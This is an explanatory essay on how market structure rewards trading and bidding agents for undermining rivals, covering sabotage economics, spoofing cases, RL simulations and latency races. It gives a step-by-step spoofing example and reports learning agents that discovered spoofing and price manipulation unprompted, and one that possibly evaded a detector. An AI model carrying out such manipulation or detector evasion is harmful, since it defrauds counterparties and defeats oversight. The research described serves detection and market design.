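# Which markets reward AI agents for undermining competing agents

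## When harming a rival pays

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out market actions without a person approving each one. Some agents are scripted, meaning they follow rules written by a programmer. Others learned their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to repeat the ones that earn reward. The newest kind run on a language model, which takes a goal in ordinary words and works out the steps. Agents trade shares, bid for advertising space, buy concert tickets, book appointments and rent computing power.

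In each of these markets, something is in short supply and a rule determines who gets it. In an auction, the highest bidder wins. A stock exchange usually fills orders at the same price in order of arrival. A booking office may use a queue or a lottery, and on a shared server, whoever controls the machine decides whose job runs. The scarce thing and the rule for allocating it make up the market's scarcity structure, which determines what an agent can do to get more. An agent can often get more by bidding higher or arriving sooner. It can sometimes also get more by making a rival bid lower or arrive later, which may take fewer resources. Economists have studied this kind of harm to rivals since the early 1980s, mostly among firms, employees and athletes, and very little of their reasoning depends on the contestants being human.

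### Four kinds of conduct

Suppose two resale agents are trying to buy the last block of seats for a concert. They are competitors because they want the same seats. The box office and the fan who later buys a seat from the winning agent are counterparties because they trade with that agent.

An agent that offers more money or connects sooner is competing harder, and its rival loses only to a better offer. If the box office accidentally lists a 100-dollar seat at 10 dollars and an agent buys it, the agent is exploiting a counterparty's mistake, and the box office bears the loss. An agent is interfering when it benefits from lowering a rival's chances or raising its costs, for example by tying up the payment service the rival relies on so that the rival's purchase fails. A rough test for interference is whether the act would still benefit the agent if the rival were gone. A higher bid or a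 faster connection would still get the seats, but blocking the payment service would gain nothing. If both agents keep resale prices above the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement, they are colluding, and they gain at the fans' expense.

*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics, distinguishes sabotage from cheating by whose performance is affected. An athlete who takes banned drugs distorts his own performance, whereas a saboteur damages someone else's, legally or not. The survey's best commercial example dates from the 1890s, when John H. Patterson of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen solely to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed. This did not make Patterson's own machines better or cheaper, but it meant those customers were again looking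 for a machine to buy.

### Raising rivals' costs

In the older theory of predatory pricing, a firm harms its competitors by selling below cost until they leave the market, then raises its price. This is expensive and the payoff is doubtful, since a large predator loses money faster than its small victims do. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a better strategy, which is to increase the competitors' costs. A firm whose costs have gone up quickly cuts its output, so the predator can raise its price or take market share at once, without having to drive the rival out or sit through a period of losses. The strategy may also cost the predator very little. For instance, a mandatory product standard can shut out competitors while being nearly free for a firm that already meets it.

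The predator can gain even when its own costs also rise. Salop and Scheffman cite an analysis of the *Pennington* antitrust case, in which an industry-wide wage contract raised labour costs for every firm but hurt the small, labour-intensive firms more than the large firms, which relied on machinery.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones, and it shows when such a trade is worth making. Hold the dominant firm's output fixed. If the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises by m, the market price rises by

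m ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

where ε is the elasticity of demand (how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises), εₛ the elasticity of the fringe's supply, and σ the dominant firm's market share. The strategy pays if this price rise exceeds the increase in the dominant firm's own average cost. Take a market share of one half, a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 2. The divisor is then 2, so adding 10 cents to the rivals' marginal cost lifts the price by 5 cents, and the dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost goes up by less than that. If buyers would all walk away at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and this source of profit disappears.

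### Sabotage in contests

Many of the markets where agents operate are more like contests, in which one participant gets the prize and the others get little or nothing, than industries with a going price. The theory of sabotage in contests started with office politics. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) asked why personnel managers favour fairly equal pay when it risks disappointing the best workers. His answer was that when pay depends on how workers rank against each other, a worker can move up either by producing more or by making colleagues produce less, and narrowing the pay differences weakens the motive to hold colleagues back. It also weakens the motive to work, as Amegashie (2013) notes in *Sabotage in Contests*, an overview of the field, so it raises output only where sabotage was already doing a lot of damage.

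What drives behaviour in this account is the prize gap, the value of winning minus the value of losing. A contestant's expected payoff is the loser's prize, plus the chance of winning times the prize gap, minus costs. Sabotage enters twice, because it raises the chance of winning and it raises the costs, among which Chowdhury and Gürtler count any expected punishment. Writing the punishment out separately gives a test for any single act. Interference pays when

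change in the chance of winning × prize gap > cost of the act + (chance of being caught × penalty)

Suppose the prize gap is 100, and harming a rival adds 0.1 to the chance of winning, costs 1, and carries a 2% risk of a penalty of 200. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the expected cost is 1 + 0.02 × 200 = 5. The act therefore earns 5 on average, so repeating it is profitable despite the occasional penalty. To bring the profit down to zero, a market designer could halve the prize gap to 50, raise the chance of detection from 2% to 4.5%, raise the penalty from 200 to 450, or change the allocation rule so that the act adds only 0.05 to the chance of winning.

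Passing the test only means that interference beats doing nothing. A contestant could instead spend the same 5 on improving its own offer, and might gain more. It can usually do both, and since the first bit of effort on its offer and the first bit of sabotage both cost little, a contestant that cares only about money will do some of each.

### What the measurements show

Saboteurs hide what they do, so good data are scarce and come mostly from laboratories and sport. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) had 336 students play 30 rounds in groups of one employer and three workers. The employer set the gap between the winner's pay and the two losers' pay at 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192. Each worker then chose how much effort to make, which raised their own output, and how much sabotage to commit, from 0 to 50, which cut the output of both colleagues. Chance also raised or lowered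 each worker's output by up to 60.

The costs were set so that theory predicted an exact level of sabotage. When workers behaved alike, one more unit of sabotage raised a worker's chance of winning by 1/120, so it was worth 1/120 of the prize gap. Sabotage at level s cost s²/20, so one more unit cost about s/10. The best level is where these two amounts are equal, which gives s = prize gap ÷ 12, or no sabotage at equal pay and 16 units at the widest gap.

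In the main version of the experiment, average sabotage was 5.7 when pay was equal and 11.0 when it was not. Across the versions, each extra unit of prize gap added 0.041 units of sabotage, about half the 0.083 that theory predicted. With equal pay, sabotage cost the students money and could not earn them any, so those who chose it evidently acted out of spite or boredom. They evidently had some scruples too, because average sabotage at equal pay fell to 2.3 when the instructions described the setting as a workplace and used the word "sabotage" instead of a neutral label. A program that simply maximised its payoff would have none of these motives and would behave as the theory predicts. It would not sabotage at equal pay, and it would respond more strongly than people did as the gap widened.

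Spanish football offers a test outside the laboratory. In 1995 the top division raised the reward for a win from two points to three and left a draw at one, so a leading team that let in an equaliser now lost two points rather than one. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, compared seasons before and after the change and found that sendings-off rose from 0.07 to 0.13 per match among leading teams and fell from 0.20 to 0.16 among trailing teams. After they controlled for the teams, the referees and the course of the match, the overall rate had not changed significantly. The larger reward for winning seems to have moved foul play towards teams with a lead to protect. Red cards are a crude measure, since they record only what a referee saw and judged serious. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, had a stronger comparison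 because they could observe the same teams in a competition whose rewards had not changed. They found that destructive play rose substantially alongside attacking play, with no net change in scoring.

Sabotage in judo appears to have increased after a 2009 rule change reduced the punishment for it but left the prize the same. A fighter who obstructs an opponent, for example by kicking a hand away to break a grip, receives a penalty. Before 2009, the first penalty gave the opponent a small score. Under the new rule, it was only a warning and did not affect the score. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) examined 1,422 fights from the 2007 and 2009 world championships. Between the two, the share of fighters with no penalty fell from 66.3% to 42.3%, and the average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. Referees may give a penalty more readily when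 it doesn't affect the score, which could explain part of the rise, but this alone is unlikely to explain a doubling.

Weaker judo fighters committed more of these acts, and stronger fighters suffered more of them. Theory predicts this pattern when only first place wins a prize, because contestants then gain most by harming the strongest rival and little by harming anyone else. Chowdhury and Gürtler also describe the reverse case, where everyone but the last contestant wins a prize and the weakest becomes the target, because each contestant needs only one other to finish below it. The allocation rule therefore affects both whether contestants harm rivals and which rivals they harm.

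### How the number of rivals changes the answer

In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) extended the analysis of sabotage from the workplace to lobbying, where interest groups can promote their own cause or undermine someone else's. He concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon because harming one rival helps all the others, while only the saboteur spends resources on it.

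If one of two equal contestants disappears, the other's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 1. If one of ten disappears, its 10% chance is split among the remaining nine, so the saboteur's chance rises from 1/10 to 1/9, a gain of about 1.1 percentage points. In general, the gain from removing one of n equal contestants is 1/(n(n − 1)), which shrinks roughly with the square of the number of contestants. The results below use the prize gap of 100 and the total expected cost of 5 from the worked example.

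| Contestants | Gain in chance of winning | Value of the gain | Profit after costs of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 1.1 | −3.9 |

The gain from sabotage shrinks in a crowded market when each act harms only one rival, but an act that harms every rival can still pay. Suppose ten equally fast agents compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. Slowing one rival to half speed raises the saboteur's chance from 10% to 10.5%, a gain worth about 0.5. Slowing all nine raises it to 18.2%, a gain worth about 8.2, so a single act that did this for the same cost of 5 would again be profitable. Chowdhury and Gürtler report an experiment that fits this pattern, in which each act of sabotage reduced every opponent's output and the size of the group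 made no difference to the amount of sabotage.

An agent can also overcome the dilution by attacking many rivals. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024), a study of contests in which the participants evaluate each other, proves that each further act of sabotage against rivals of the same type is worth more than the one before. In the field of ten, removing the first rival raises the saboteur's chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points, while removing the ninth raises it from 1/2 to certainty. At a cost of 5 per rival, attacking one loses money, but attacking all nine costs 45 and is worth 90. An agent able to plan the whole campaign might therefore go through with it, even though one that weighs each act separately would never begin. This is a reason to be careful with markets where an act against one rival is easily repeated against the next, as is often the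 case in software.

### Interference without hostility

The test does not involve malice. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage, which a player commits expecting a material benefit, from nastiness, in which a player may destroy another's winnings for pleasure. An agent will interfere if a rival's failure advances its objective, it can take an action that makes the rival fail, and it gets feedback that the action worked.

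With a scripted agent, the programmer notices that a tactic works and writes it in, so any intent is the programmer's. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn such a tactic without anyone noticing that it works. For example, an agent might request time on a shared server and be free to vary how many requests it sends. When it sends many, the server slows down for the other users, and the agent gets its slot more often. Training strengthens whatever came before the reward, so the agent ends up sending many requests, even if it has no representation of the other users. A language-model agent can skip this trial and error, because it can infer from a description of the market that delaying a rival would help, and try it the first time.

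The easiest requirement to overlook is feedback that shows an agent whether interference works. If removing a rival raises the agent's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, a handful of attempts will reveal the effect. If it raises the chance from 10% to 11.1%, the agent would need about 6,000 attempts with the tactic and as many without it to distinguish the effect from chance (at two standard errors). Dilution therefore makes interference harder to learn as well as less profitable. This gives less protection in faster markets, such as advertising auctions, where 12,000 attempts is not very many, than in job applications, where that many would take a lifetime.

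The penalty often falls outside this loop, because a regulator fines the company that runs the agent, perhaps years later. Unless someone builds the expected fine into the agent's reward, the agent optimises as if the fine were zero. If the chance of being caught in the worked example rises from 2% to 10%, the act brings the company 10 and costs it 1 + 0.1 × 200 = 21, so the company should stop, but the agent's training signal still shows a gain of 10 for a cost of 1.

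## Spoofing: false orders aimed at other trading algorithms

Spoofing on financial exchanges means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. It pays within a second, so a fine that arrives years later does little to discourage it.

Exchanges keep the waiting offers to buy and sell in an order book. A trader can add a limit order to the book, which names a price and waits for somebody to accept it. A trader in a hurry can send a market order, which trades at once with the best offer on the other side. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, the lowest offer to sell is the best ask, and the difference between them is the spread. Traders who wait avoid paying the spread but may never trade, so they compete for incoming market orders. The exchange fills the limit orders with the best price first and, among those at the same price, the ones that arrived earliest.

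Suppose a share has a best bid of $10.00 and a best ask of $10.02, and a spoofer wants to buy quickly at $10.00. It places a small buy order at $10.00 and a much larger sell order at $10.02. Other algorithms treat the extra shares for sale as a sign that the price is about to fall, and sell at $10.00 before it does. One of those sales fills the small order, and the spoofer cancels the large one. It then does the same in reverse, with a small sell order at $10.02 and a large buy order at $10.00. The profit is two cents a share, and the main risk is that someone fills a large order before the spoofer cancels it.

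Spoofing works only on traders who read the order book. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market in which some agents predicted prices from recent orders and others ignored the book, and false orders directly misled only the readers. Ignoring the book is a poor defence, though, because reading it is profitable when the orders are genuine. When the researchers worked out which strategies agents would settle on, a spoofer's presence reduced the share of readers but did not eliminate them, so spoofing could still work.

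### The Coscia case

Judge Kenneth Ripple's 2017 opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *USA v. Michael Coscia*, describes a spoofing program in detail. Coscia, a commodities trader, hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two scripted agents called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy", which Park understood to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms.

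In one round of trading in copper futures (contracts to buy or sell copper at a later date), Coscia's program offered to sell five contracts above the market price, at 32755 in the exchange's units. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the five contracts sold. Next it bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The program bought the five contracts one price step below its earlier sale and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or about $3 for each large order.

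The programs cancelled a large order after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or when part of it filled or the small order filled completely. The small orders had no comparable protection against being filled. Consistent with this design, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. On a second exchange, he accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent futures during the two months he used the software.

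Most of the traders who lost money were also using algorithms. A witness from Citadel put the firm's loss at $480 in 400 milliseconds, one from Teza Technologies reported losing $10,000 in an hour, and the founder of XTX Markets estimated a loss in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Traders testified that the large orders had tricked their algorithms, and that some had stopped trading in the market as a result.

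A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison. On appeal, he argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing clearly distinguished his orders from theirs. The appeal court replied that the difference is intent, because under US law a trader is spoofing if he places an order already intending to cancel it before anybody can accept it. A fill-or-kill order, which is cancelled unless somebody accepts all of it immediately, is legal because the trader hopes it will fill. Coscia's programs cancelled his large orders as soon as they were at risk of being filled.

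Coscia began the trading in August 2011 and was indicted in October 2014. A reinforcement-learning agent in his position would have received tens of thousands of rewards before the first sign of a penalty.

In April 2015, the Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, an independent trader, with 22 counts including fraud and manipulation. He had allegedly used an algorithm to place about $200 million of orders that seemed to bet on a falling market, and changed them 19,000 times before cancelling them. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues put his profit at $40 million. The orders preceded the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and quickly recovered. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, held Sarao responsible for significant order imbalances, but the paper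 notes that later researchers doubt he caused the crash.

Large firms have been caught as well. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reports that the CFTC concluded 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a $920 million settlement, the largest until then.

### How ordinary actions add up to spoofing

Coscia asked for a decoy. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked whether an algorithm would arrive at one if nobody had asked. They start with the signal that other traders react to, the volume imbalance:

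imbalance = (V_b − V_a) ÷ (V_b + V_a)

where V_b is the number of shares waiting at the best bid and V_a the number waiting at the best ask. Values near 1 suggest strong buying pressure and values near −1 strong selling pressure. The researchers call the book buy-heavy above 1/3, sell-heavy below −1/3, and neutral in between. In April 2023, Apple shares had on average 583 shares waiting at the best bid and 600 at the best ask, which gives an imbalance of about −0.01. In a book of that size, one extra sell order for 570 shares is enough to make it sell-heavy.

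Their Apple data show how much difference this makes to a trader waiting to buy:

| State of the book | Market sell orders per second | Average size (shares) | Shares sold per second | Chance that a bid fills within one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 0.606 | 64.29 | 39.0 | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 0.179 | 103.11 | 18.5 | 15.0% |
| Buy-heavy | 0.058 | 135.29 | 7.8 | 11.8% |

Sell orders arrive 3.4 times as often in a sell-heavy book as in a neutral one, but they are smaller. The volume therefore roughly doubles, from 18.5 shares a second (0.179 orders × 103.11 shares) to 39.0 (0.606 × 64.29). The chance that a waiting bid fills within a second rises by seven percentage points. These figures probably overstate how much selling a spoofer would attract by making the book equally sell-heavy with a false order, since most of the sell-heavy books in the data were presumably sell-heavy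 for a real reason, such as bad news that was also making people sell.

The agent in their model is a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the spread. At each step it can place a small or large limit order on either side, send a market order to buy or sell one share, or do nothing. Limit orders expire before the next step. Spoofing in the model is a sequence of two actions, a large order on one side and then an order on the other side at the next step.

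The agent's reward at each step is the change in its wealth minus α × inventory², where inventory is the number of shares it holds (or owes) and α is its inventory aversion. Suppose it holds one share and would rather hold none. It can sell immediately and give up half the spread, or offer the share at the best ask and wait. It can also place a large buy order first, which makes the order book buy-heavy, and offer the share for sale at the next step, when more buyers are arriving. But somebody may sell to it in the meantime, leaving it with two shares and raising its inventory penalty from α to 4α. The agent will accept this risk for a better chance of selling if its α is low enough, and will otherwise trade honestly.

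Cartea and colleagues prove that spoofing is part of the best strategy, for some range of α, if the book meets two conditions. First, tilting the book towards one side must make waiting orders on the other side more likely to fill. Second, a waiting sell order must be more likely to fill than a waiting buy order when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when it is sell-heavy. All six Nasdaq stocks they tested (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) met both conditions, whether the agent acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second. The proof applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy, however it learns. It doesn't show that real firms set α within the range, which shrinks as the spread narrows because there is less to gain by waiting.

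One can dispute whether the list of actions is neutral. The model lets at most one share of a large order trade, so a large order that fills earns the same as a small one and differs only in its effect on the imbalance. A designer who put large orders on the list would already have supplied half of the tactic and removed most of its risk. By contrast, Coscia's large orders at times exposed him to as much as $50 million.

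### What simulated agents learned

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), the earliest of the reinforcement-learning studies, modelled a trader building a portfolio as a walk across a small grid. Each step was an honest purchase or sale, and a blocked square was a contract that is hard to trade. The agent was also given ready-made manipulative versions of the same steps, which moved the block out of the way. When both kinds of step carried a penalty of 1, manipulation was among the best actions in most positions, and from one position it shortened the route to the goal from four steps to two.

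The researchers then tried two remedies. Manipulation persisted when they made it fail half the time, or even nine times in ten, but stopped when they raised its cost to 4.53. That cost applies to every manipulative act, so a real fine, which only some offenders pay, would have to be much larger. The researchers also computed the best route from a complete description of the grid, so the agent did not have to discover anything. The study is therefore evidence about incentives, but provides little evidence about whether an agent would stumble on spoofing.

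Byrd came closer to testing that. His simulated market had 1,000 slower traders and ten high-frequency agents that predicted prices from the order book. He added an agent trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that continually updates its estimate of each action's value in each situation. The agent's reward was its trading profit, less a small charge for each request to the exchange. It could buy at once, place a waiting buy order slightly below the market, move that order as the market moved, cancel it, sell its shares or do nothing. No single action was a spoof, but the waiting orders were large enough to influence the high-frequency agents' predictions.

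To judge the results, Byrd trained a detector on the orders of a hand-written spoofer. The spoofer bought shares, placed large bids that it would not allow to fill, and sold once others had bid up the price. The detector scores a sequence of 20 orders and cancellations from 0 to 1. After ten simulated days of training, the profit-seeking agent scored 0.755 on average. A restricted version that couldn't place waiting orders or cancel them scored zero and made much less money.

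| Version of the agent | Spoofing score | Agent's daily profit | Daily result of the average order-book reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Unrestricted, reward cut when the score is high | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Unrestricted, suspicious actions made less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The last two rows show Byrd's remedy, which penalises detected spoofing during training. In one version, the agent's reward for a profitable sale is multiplied by one minus the detector's score, so a sale at the end of an obvious spoof earns almost no reward. Byrd concludes that these agents make good profits without learning to spoof. But the final column shows that the order-book readers still lost nearly fifty times as much to the guided agents as to the restricted agent, so the guided agents may have found a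 way of misleading them that the detector was not trained to recognise. Byrd says that the guidance can only inhibit what the detector recognises.

Banning cancellations would not prevent all manipulation either, because an agent can also move prices with real trades. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) describes earlier work by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm (a program that improves strategies by mutation and selection) discovered a "pump and dump". It bought to push the price up, trend-following agents bought as well, and it sold to them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that Shearer and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent only to make a profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a reference price that other contracts depend on.

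Gu and colleagues studied which markets make spoofing profitable. Their spoofer always placed a false bid for 200 units and a real offer to sell one, and the learning algorithm chose only the price of the real offer, so the study did not test whether an agent would discover spoofing. They varied the market's liquidity (how easily traders could buy or sell without moving the price) by changing how closely a market maker packed its orders around the asset's estimated value. The best price for the spoofer's real offer was 10 ticks (the smallest price steps) above that value in the most liquid of nine markets and 140 ticks above it in the least liquid, where spoofing was far more profitable.

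A busy market maker reduces the reward for spoofing. Its visible sell orders counteract the impression of strong demand. They are also cheaper than the spoofer's offer, so when the false bid does attract buyers, the market maker often sells to them first.

An exchange could also hide part of the order book. Wang and colleagues tested a design that conceals the best few price levels on both sides, which makes it harder to place a false order that looks convincing but is unlikely to fill. They also tested spoofers that probed the market to find the hidden prices, but the cost and risk of probing exceeded the gains. Honest traders lose the same information, however, so hiding levels helps only in markets where spoofing does more harm than that loss.

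### When the victim is also a competitor

Spoofing directly harms the spoofer's counterparties, who sell too low or buy too high. Unlike the ticket agent that blocks a rival's payment, a spoofer would earn nothing without its victims, because it profits by trading with them.

A false sell order may even benefit the spoofer's competitors, because it brings in sellers for everyone waiting to buy at that price, and those who joined the queue earlier trade first. When Cartea and colleagues put two learning market makers in the same market, the agents' behavior depended on how many shares each held at the start. They learned either to take advantage of each other's false orders or to let one agent do most of the spoofing while the other profited from it. Konrad's argument about sabotage applies here too, since the spoofer bears the risk and shares the benefit with its rivals. However, Cartea and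 colleagues' model leaves out competition between the two agents' own limit orders, so it may overstate how much they would cooperate.

Over a longer period, a spoofer's counterparties can also be its competitors. Citadel, Teza and XTX lost money to Coscia as counterparties, but they also traded in the same markets at similar speeds. When such a firm withdraws, its orders no longer compete with the spoofer's small orders for the next trader who wants to trade immediately. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Coscia was trying to drive rivals out, and he had a reason not to, because each departure left him with one fewer algorithm to mislead.

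In Byrd's simulation, the spoofer's rivals lost far more than the spoofer gained. Multiplying his per-agent averages by the number of agents gives a total loss of about $7.0 million a day for the ten order-book readers when the unrestricted agent was in the market. The spoofer gained $62,000, less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 slower traders, whom the readers had probably been exploiting before. At Coscia's sentencing, the court used his $1.4 million gain as a substitute for his victims' losses because tracing thousands of anonymous trades was impractical. In Byrd's market, the same method would have understated the readers' losses by a factor of more than 100.

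Some false orders target competitors directly. The CFTC's examples of spoofing include orders meant to overload a price quotation system or delay another party's trades. Traders call this quote stuffing, and it works by congesting systems, so it belongs with the competition for speed.

### Intent when nobody planned the tactic

The case against Coscia rested partly on what he had asked for and how Park had built the program. If a firm trains an agent by reinforcement learning, the only instruction may be to make money, and there may be no cancellation rule for a prosecutor to show a jury. Prosecutors would still have the trading record, including any gap between the fill rates of large and small orders. The appeal court accepted that circumstantial evidence can prove intent, but it relied on the evidence as a whole. The statistics alone would show only what the agent did, and a conviction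 also requires proof that somebody at the firm intended it.

Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Byrd infers that a firm whose agent accidentally learned to spoof might not currently be breaking the rule. That defence would presumably weaken if the firm saw the pattern in its own records and left the agent running.

Cartea and colleagues found a second gap in the US definition, which is based on the intent to cancel. Their market maker sometimes does better if its large order fills, because it can then resell quickly in the book it has just tilted. In the Amazon case they plotted, spoofing was worthwhile only under those conditions. Misleading other traders with an order that the agent can profit from having filled does not fit the definition. The US definition also applies only to commodity markets. The European Union's market abuse regulation covers orders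 that give a misleading signal about supply or demand. It is easier to apply to a learned tactic because a regulator can look for the signal in the order book.

Firms rarely disclose how they produced their trading programs, so it is hard to say how many learning agents were trading in late 2026. Automated trading is common, and so is the use of volume imbalance as a signal, which spoofers exploit. In a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, cited by Cartea and colleagues, trading firms reported that their algorithms used between 100 and 1,000 inputs, with volume imbalance among the most important. That regulator and the OECD have both warned that algorithms could learn to manipulate markets. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a review with proposals for governing AI in finance, concludes that spoofing by agents arises often. That conclusion is too strong, because the evidence comes from simulations,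 some of which had spoofing built in.

European rules require firms to test their trading algorithms for unintended behaviour, but a test that replays recorded orders won't reveal spoofing. The recorded traders can't react to a false order, so spoofing earns nothing and the agent has no reason to do it. The tactic would appear only after the agent started learning in a live market. A simulation like Byrd's, in which other agents read the order book and respond, can reveal spoofing beforehand.

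## Speed races and deliberate congestion on stock exchanges

A spoofer creates a false signal for other algorithms to react to. Most market signals are genuine, and trading firms compete to react to them first.

Suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index at $50.00 each. The price of S&P futures jumps in Chicago, and anyone watching can work out that a share of the fund is now worth $50.05. If another firm buys the shares before the market maker cancels the outdated offer, that firm makes $5 and the market maker loses $5. The price jump therefore starts a race between firms trying to buy at the old price and the market maker trying to cancel. Traders call the buyers' tactic sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage (latency is the delay between an event and the response to it).

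Exchanges create the race by processing the messages about a share one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if several firms see the news at the same instant and use identical equipment, one of them comes first and takes the whole prize. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) presents a model in which N equally fast firms each win 1/N of the races. A market maker facing five equally fast snipers therefore cancels in time in one race out of six and loses money in the other five. It widens its spread to cover the loss, so ordinary investors pay for the sniping.

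Firms spend heavily on microwave links and specialised hardware to win these races. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the spending as a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm has to invest to avoid falling behind and the investments cancel out. The racing agents are almost certainly scripted, because a few millionths of a second is too short for anything more elaborate.

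### What failed messages reveal

Ordinary market data show the winner of a race but not the losers, because an order that arrives too late to trade never changes the order book. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the London Stock Exchange's message data, which also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Their sample has 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest London shares, from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, price and side of the book at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

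The 100 largest shares averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares, although the average race was worth only about £2. In a fifth of races, the winning trade was showing a loss one second later.

Six firms won 82% of the races and lost 87% of them, because they entered so many. They did about 80% of the trading against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes. Much of the money therefore passed from slower participants to these six.

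Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping profits equal 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of trading outside races. Investors were paying a spread of just over 3 basis points, so trading could be about 17% cheaper without sniping. The profits came to roughly £60 million a year in the UK. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how far apart in time two messages can be and still count as one race. Projecting from the same 2015 data gives $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made trading unusually heavy.

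A new count of races would require data on failed messages from another exchange. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) used the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's public data feed and could only treat races as the leading explanation for orders that arrive microseconds apart. The competition appears to have become closer. According to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), about ten firms were reacting to events in the busiest products on Eurex, its derivatives exchange, within 43 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of the fastest time the system allowed.

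### Delay as a substitute for speed

The result of a race depends only on the difference between arrival times, so delaying a single rival's message by 10 microseconds helps a firm as much as sending its own 10 microseconds sooner. At the London margins, either would decide a large share of races. Asking whether an act would still be profitable without the rival usually identifies interference, but this test is less helpful here because a firm without rivals would not need the extra speed either. Congestion differs from a faster cable in that it works only by delaying the rival's message.

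The prize gap is about £2 for both sides, since a sniper that wins makes £2 instead of nothing and a market maker that cancels in time avoids losing £2. In a race between two equal firms, sabotage that turned an even chance of winning into a certainty would be worth £1, which is less than most kinds of sabotage cost. However, sabotage that worked all day would be worth about £540 for each stock, and orders that never trade can cost very little to send.

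Congestion can delay every rival at once, so it avoids the dilution that Konrad described. But it may delay the sender too. If a flood of orders creates a queue in front of the matching engine (the computer that pairs buyers with sellers), the sender's next order has to wait in it. The tactic is profitable only if the sender escapes the delay. For example, rivals' computers may have to read thousands of new orders that the sender knows it can ignore, or the flood may slow a data feed that the sender doesn't use.

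### Evidence of quote stuffing

Quote stuffing is the alleged practice of flooding an exchange with orders and cancelling them almost immediately to delay other traders. *Quote Stuffing* (Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness, 2016) found at least one such burst of orders and cancellations during 2010 in over 74% of the securities listed on US exchanges. Trading costs and volatility were higher during the bursts. But software faults and market makers that keep adjusting their prices can also produce bursts, so the 74% figure measures unusual activity and gives little idea of how often anyone meant to cause a delay.

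Gai, Yao and Ye looked for more specific evidence of deliberate congestion in *The Externalities of High Frequency Trading* (2014). In 2010, Nasdaq sent out its data through six channels and assigned shares to them alphabetically by ticker, with A and B in the first channel, C and D in the second, and so on. A flood of orders in one share would slow the data for others in its channel, but an ordinary investor has no reason to care which channel a share is in. The researchers counted messages for 2,377 shares, minute by minute, over 55 trading days. After adjusting for market-wide activity, they found that a share's message count still tended to rise and fall with those of other shares in its channel.

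*Know Thy Model*, a critique on a trader's blog, argues that this pattern can appear without any quote stuffing. It runs the same kind of regression on random numbers. The regression showed no channel effect when every simulated share was equally busy on average. It showed effects about as large as the published ones when a few shares in each channel were much busier than the rest and the number of busy shares changed from day to day. The critique also objects that the original count includes messages from completed trades, which cannot be quote stuffing.

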